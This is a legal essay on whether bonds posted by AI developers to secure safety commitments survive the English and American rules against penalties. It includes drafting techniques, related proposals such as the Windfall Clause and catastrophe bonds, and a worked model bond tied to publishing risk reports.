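A bond big enough to deter a developer will often far exceed anyone's provable loss, and the penalty rule developed to stop people collecting on such bonds. The UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) describes the history. By the early sixteenth century, people commonly backed a promise with a bond to pay a fixed sum, which lapsed if they kept the promise. If they broke it, the other side could claim the whole sum without proving any loss. English judges came to think this unfair, and by the end of the eighteenth century they were limiting claimants to their actual losses.

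The early rule had an exception that might have suited a safety bond, because judges intervened only if money could put things right. In 1720 Lord Macclesfield refused to help someone facing a forfeiture that was never meant as compensation, "for there can be none". But nineteenth-century judges rebuilt the rule on the idea that punishing a breach of contract is against public policy. In *Cavendish*, Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption called the rule "an ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice which has not weathered well".

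The UK Supreme Court kept the rule against penalties but relaxed it. An English court will now refuse to enforce a payment for breach only if it is "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In the case before the court, Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in his advertising business and promised not to compete with it. If he competed, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and have to sell his other shares cheaply. The court enforced both terms, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* reported.

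The Supreme Court decided a parking dispute at the same time. Barry Beavis had overstayed a two-hour limit at a retail park in Chelmsford and objected to an £85 charge, according to New Law Journal's *Bad news on parking from Supreme Court* (2015). The operator, ParkingEye, lost nothing from his extra time, but it still won because it had a legitimate interest in making people leave so that others could park. Davies and Curtain (2015) concluded from the decision that compensation needn't be the only legitimate interest, and that calling a clause a deterrent doesn't settle whether it is a penalty.

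This helps a safety bond considerably, since a charity that tests AI models has a good reason to want safety reports on time, even if it can't estimate what a late one would cost it. But $4 billion is far more than £85, and the deterrence formula bases the sum on what the developer would gain by breaking its promise, whereas the English test considers what the payee has at stake. A government could point to the safety of its whole population, but a small charity would find it much harder to justify the same sum.

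American law is stricter. Under section 356 of the Restatement, an agreed payment must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Under the same section, a penalty in a bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss, so a payee that has lost nothing may be unable to collect.

California's rule favors the payee somewhat more. Under section 1671 of its Civil Code, an agreed payment in a business contract is valid unless the party challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. The rule for consumer contracts is stricter. But in *Ridgley v Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the state's Supreme Court held that the sum must be reasonably related to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated. A $4 billion payment to a charity with a $10 million budget would probably fail that test.

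Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, modelled how large a pledge courts would enforce from a company that promises to keep humans capable of overriding its AI. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, took four times the actual loss as roughly England's historical limit, and compensation alone as the limit in the United States. Bauer calibrated these figures from legal sources, and they don't measure what courts would do with a safety bond. Bauer also identifies a circular problem, in which courts will protect an interest in human oversight only if customers are really paying for it, but customers will pay only if they expect courts to enforce the pledges that make the oversight believable.

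If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors might attack the bond as a penalty, even if the developer would have avoided doing so to protect its reputation. An English court that found the clause to be a penalty would refuse to enforce it at all, and the payee would have to prove its ordinary damages.

### Drafting around the penalty rule

The most useful technique is to promise only the payment, not the action that would avoid it. The English rule against penalties applies only to payments for breach of contract. If a developer promises the charity a report and agrees to pay $5 million for breaking that promise, the payment can be a penalty. If its only promise is to pay $5 million unless a report appears by 30 June, missing that date isn't a breach of contract, and the UK Supreme Court said that such a payment can't be a penalty.

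Judges look at a clause's substance as well as its wording. In *Ridgley*, the borrowers had to pay six months' interest for repaying a loan early, but only if they had been late with an instalment. The court treated the charge as a penalty for lateness. In *Blank v Borden* (1974), the same court had enforced a fee that a homeowner owed her estate agent for taking her house off the market, because she had a real choice between leaving it for sale and paying. A bond should give the developer a similar choice.

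With this technique, the developer hasn't promised the charity a report, so failing to publish one isn't a breach and the charity couldn't ask a judge to order publication. This hardly matters for a late report, but it matters a lot for a dangerous release. In that case, the developer might do better to promise one body, such as a government, that it won't release the model, and to give a separate bond to another. A suspicious court might still read the two documents together.

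The drafter can also base the sum on what the payee would have to spend. If the charity would commission its own tests for about $5 million when a report is missing, the drafter can state this in the bond and include the estimate. The sum should rise with the seriousness of the failure, because a clause that charges the same amount for a one-day delay as for a year without a report looks like a punishment.

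Finally, the law can require the bond. Rhode Island once let a railway company extend its line if it gave the state a $100,000 bond to guarantee that it would finish the work. The company went bankrupt without finishing, and its creditors wanted the money. In *Clark v Barnard* (1883), the US Supreme Court let the state keep all of it without proving any loss, because the legislature had required the bond in exchange for permission to extend the line. A state that required a bond before a developer could release its most capable models would be in a similar position, and could ask for a far larger sum than a charity could.

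### What others have proposed

The Windfall Clause is the most fully worked-out legal proposal for a binding promise by AI companies. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, a company that made $5 trillion in profit in a $268 trillion world economy would owe about $488 billion.

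Any safety bond would look small next to that sum, but the penalty rule poses little risk to the promise to pay it, because making a profit isn't a breach. Shareholders might object, though. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that a court in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, would let directors make the promise while the chance of such profits was low. They also expected shareholders to have only about three years from the signing to challenge it. Directors who posted a bond they expected to get back could make a similar argument.

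Recent proposals mostly concern insurance. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for natural disasters. Investors earn high interest on the money they put up, but lose some or all of that money if a specified disaster happens. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) found that nobody had created such a bond for AI, because the market has no accepted trigger. For example, a model might go offline without causing the losses the bond was meant to cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that these bonds are expensive, because investors must put up the full amount in advance, and that they can't replace safety standards and audits.

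A catastrophe bond works differently from a safety bond because the investors, rather than the developer, lose money when a disaster happens. A reckless developer would have to pay investors more interest, which gives it some reason to be careful. But once it has sold the bond, a disaster costs it less than it would have without the bond.

A proposal published in Lawfare would make other frontier developers share responsibility for harm that the developer at fault couldn't afford to pay for. That would give developers a reason to watch one another, which a bond posted by one company doesn't.

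### A model bond

The bond below covers one duty, loosely based on Anthropic's promise to publish regular Risk Reports. The names, dates and sums are invented.

1. **Form.** The developer and the charity sign this bond as a deed under English law on 15 January 2027. In return, the charity will publish a free plain-language summary of each report within 60 days.
2. **Money.** By 1 February 2027 the developer will transfer $20 million to the trustee, a bank with no other business with the developer. The trustee will hold it in short-term government debt and pay the interest to the developer.
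3. **Condition.** The dates are 30 June and 31 December in 2027 and 2028. A complete report is one on the developer's public website that has a section on every model with its own entry on the developer's price list 30 days earlier. Each section must give the safety tests, their results, the safeguards, and the developer's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The developer does not promise to publish a report.
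4. **Payment.** If no complete report appears by a date, the trustee will pay the charity $250,000 for each day until one does, up to $5 million per report. The charity estimates that replacing a missing report with its own tests would cost $5 million.
5. **Decision.** An arbitration institution will choose the evaluator from five people named in a schedule. The evaluator will raise any objection within 5 days of the date, give the developer 7 days to reply, and publish a decision within another 14. The decision is final except for fraud or obvious error. The evaluator's fee is the same whatever the decision, and the developer pays it in advance.
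6. **Payee.** The charity may spend the money only on independent tests of the developer's models. If it accepts other money from the developer, a second named charity takes its place.
7. **Changes.** No change to the developer's safety framework affects this bond.
8. **Return.** Ninety days after each date, the trustee will return whatever part of that report's $5 million it does not owe the charity.
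9. **Renewal.** By 30 June 2028 the developer will announce whether it will renew the bond, and on what terms.

If the bond sets aside $5 million for each report, the developer always has money to lose by skipping the next one, even if it has missed the first three. If the chance of having to pay is 95%, the bond deters the developer from skipping a report whenever doing so would gain it less than $4.75 million. The staff time saved might be worth less than that, but avoiding the embarrassment of publishing an alarming test result just before a share offering would probably be worth more.

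Now suppose that on 31 May 2027 the price list has entries for two models, Atlas and a cheaper version called Atlas Fast. The developer publishes its report on 28 June, with a section on Atlas only. On 5 July the evaluator objects that Atlas Fast is missing.

The developer replies that Atlas Fast is the same model, compressed to run more cheaply, so the Atlas tests cover it. It may well be right about the technology, but the bond's only test is whether Atlas Fast had its own entry on the price list, and it did. The developer adds a section on 9 July, nine days late, and the evaluator publishes a decision on 26 July. The trustee pays the charity $2.25 million and returns the other $2.75 million on 28 September.

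If the bond had instead required a section on every "significantly different model", the evaluator would have had to decide how different the two models were, which could have led to a dispute as complicated as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The evaluator can decide easily using the price list, although $2.25 million is a lot to pay for omitting a section that might have been only one paragraph long.

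### How the model bond could fail

The developer could publish four useless reports and still get all its money back, as long as they were complete and on time, because the bond requires reasons for thinking the risk acceptable but doesn't require those reasons to be good. It could also advertise a "$20 million safety bond" to customers who wouldn't guess that the bond covers little more than a publication deadline. Letting the evaluator reject poor reasoning would make the bond more useful, but also much easier to dispute. It would probably be better to keep this bond as it is and post a larger one that the developer forfeits if it releases a model before an outside review.

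The price list is a clear test, but a developer with a reason to evade it could list both models under one name or sell a dangerous model only through private contracts. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would use similar loopholes to escape the Windfall Clause. The bond could require the developer to act in good faith, but *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that English judges tend to read such clauses narrowly. The paper recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start and prohibiting the most likely evasions one by one. For example, the bond could cover any model that more than 1,000 customers can use, whatever it is called.

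The evaluator might favour the developer. Only a few organisations know how to test frontier models, and most of them need developers' cooperation. An evaluator with a fixed fee earns the same whatever it decides, but might still hope for a contract next year. The bond could bar the evaluator from working for the developer for two years afterwards, though this would leave even fewer candidates. Publishing every decision would also help, because outsiders can see the same website and price list as the evaluator and would notice an absurd ruling.

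The developer could also keep to the bond until 31 December 2028 and then decline to renew it. It would have most reason to do this if it expected its next AI model to be much more dangerous. The model bond gives the public six months' warning, and a rolling bond, which continues until the developer has given a year's notice, would give more. Bankers use a harsher version for letters of credit, in which the payee can collect the whole sum if the bank won't renew and the customer doesn't find a replacement in time. Such a term would make it expensive for the developer to leave, but the developer would have to accept it before knowing what its next AI model could do.
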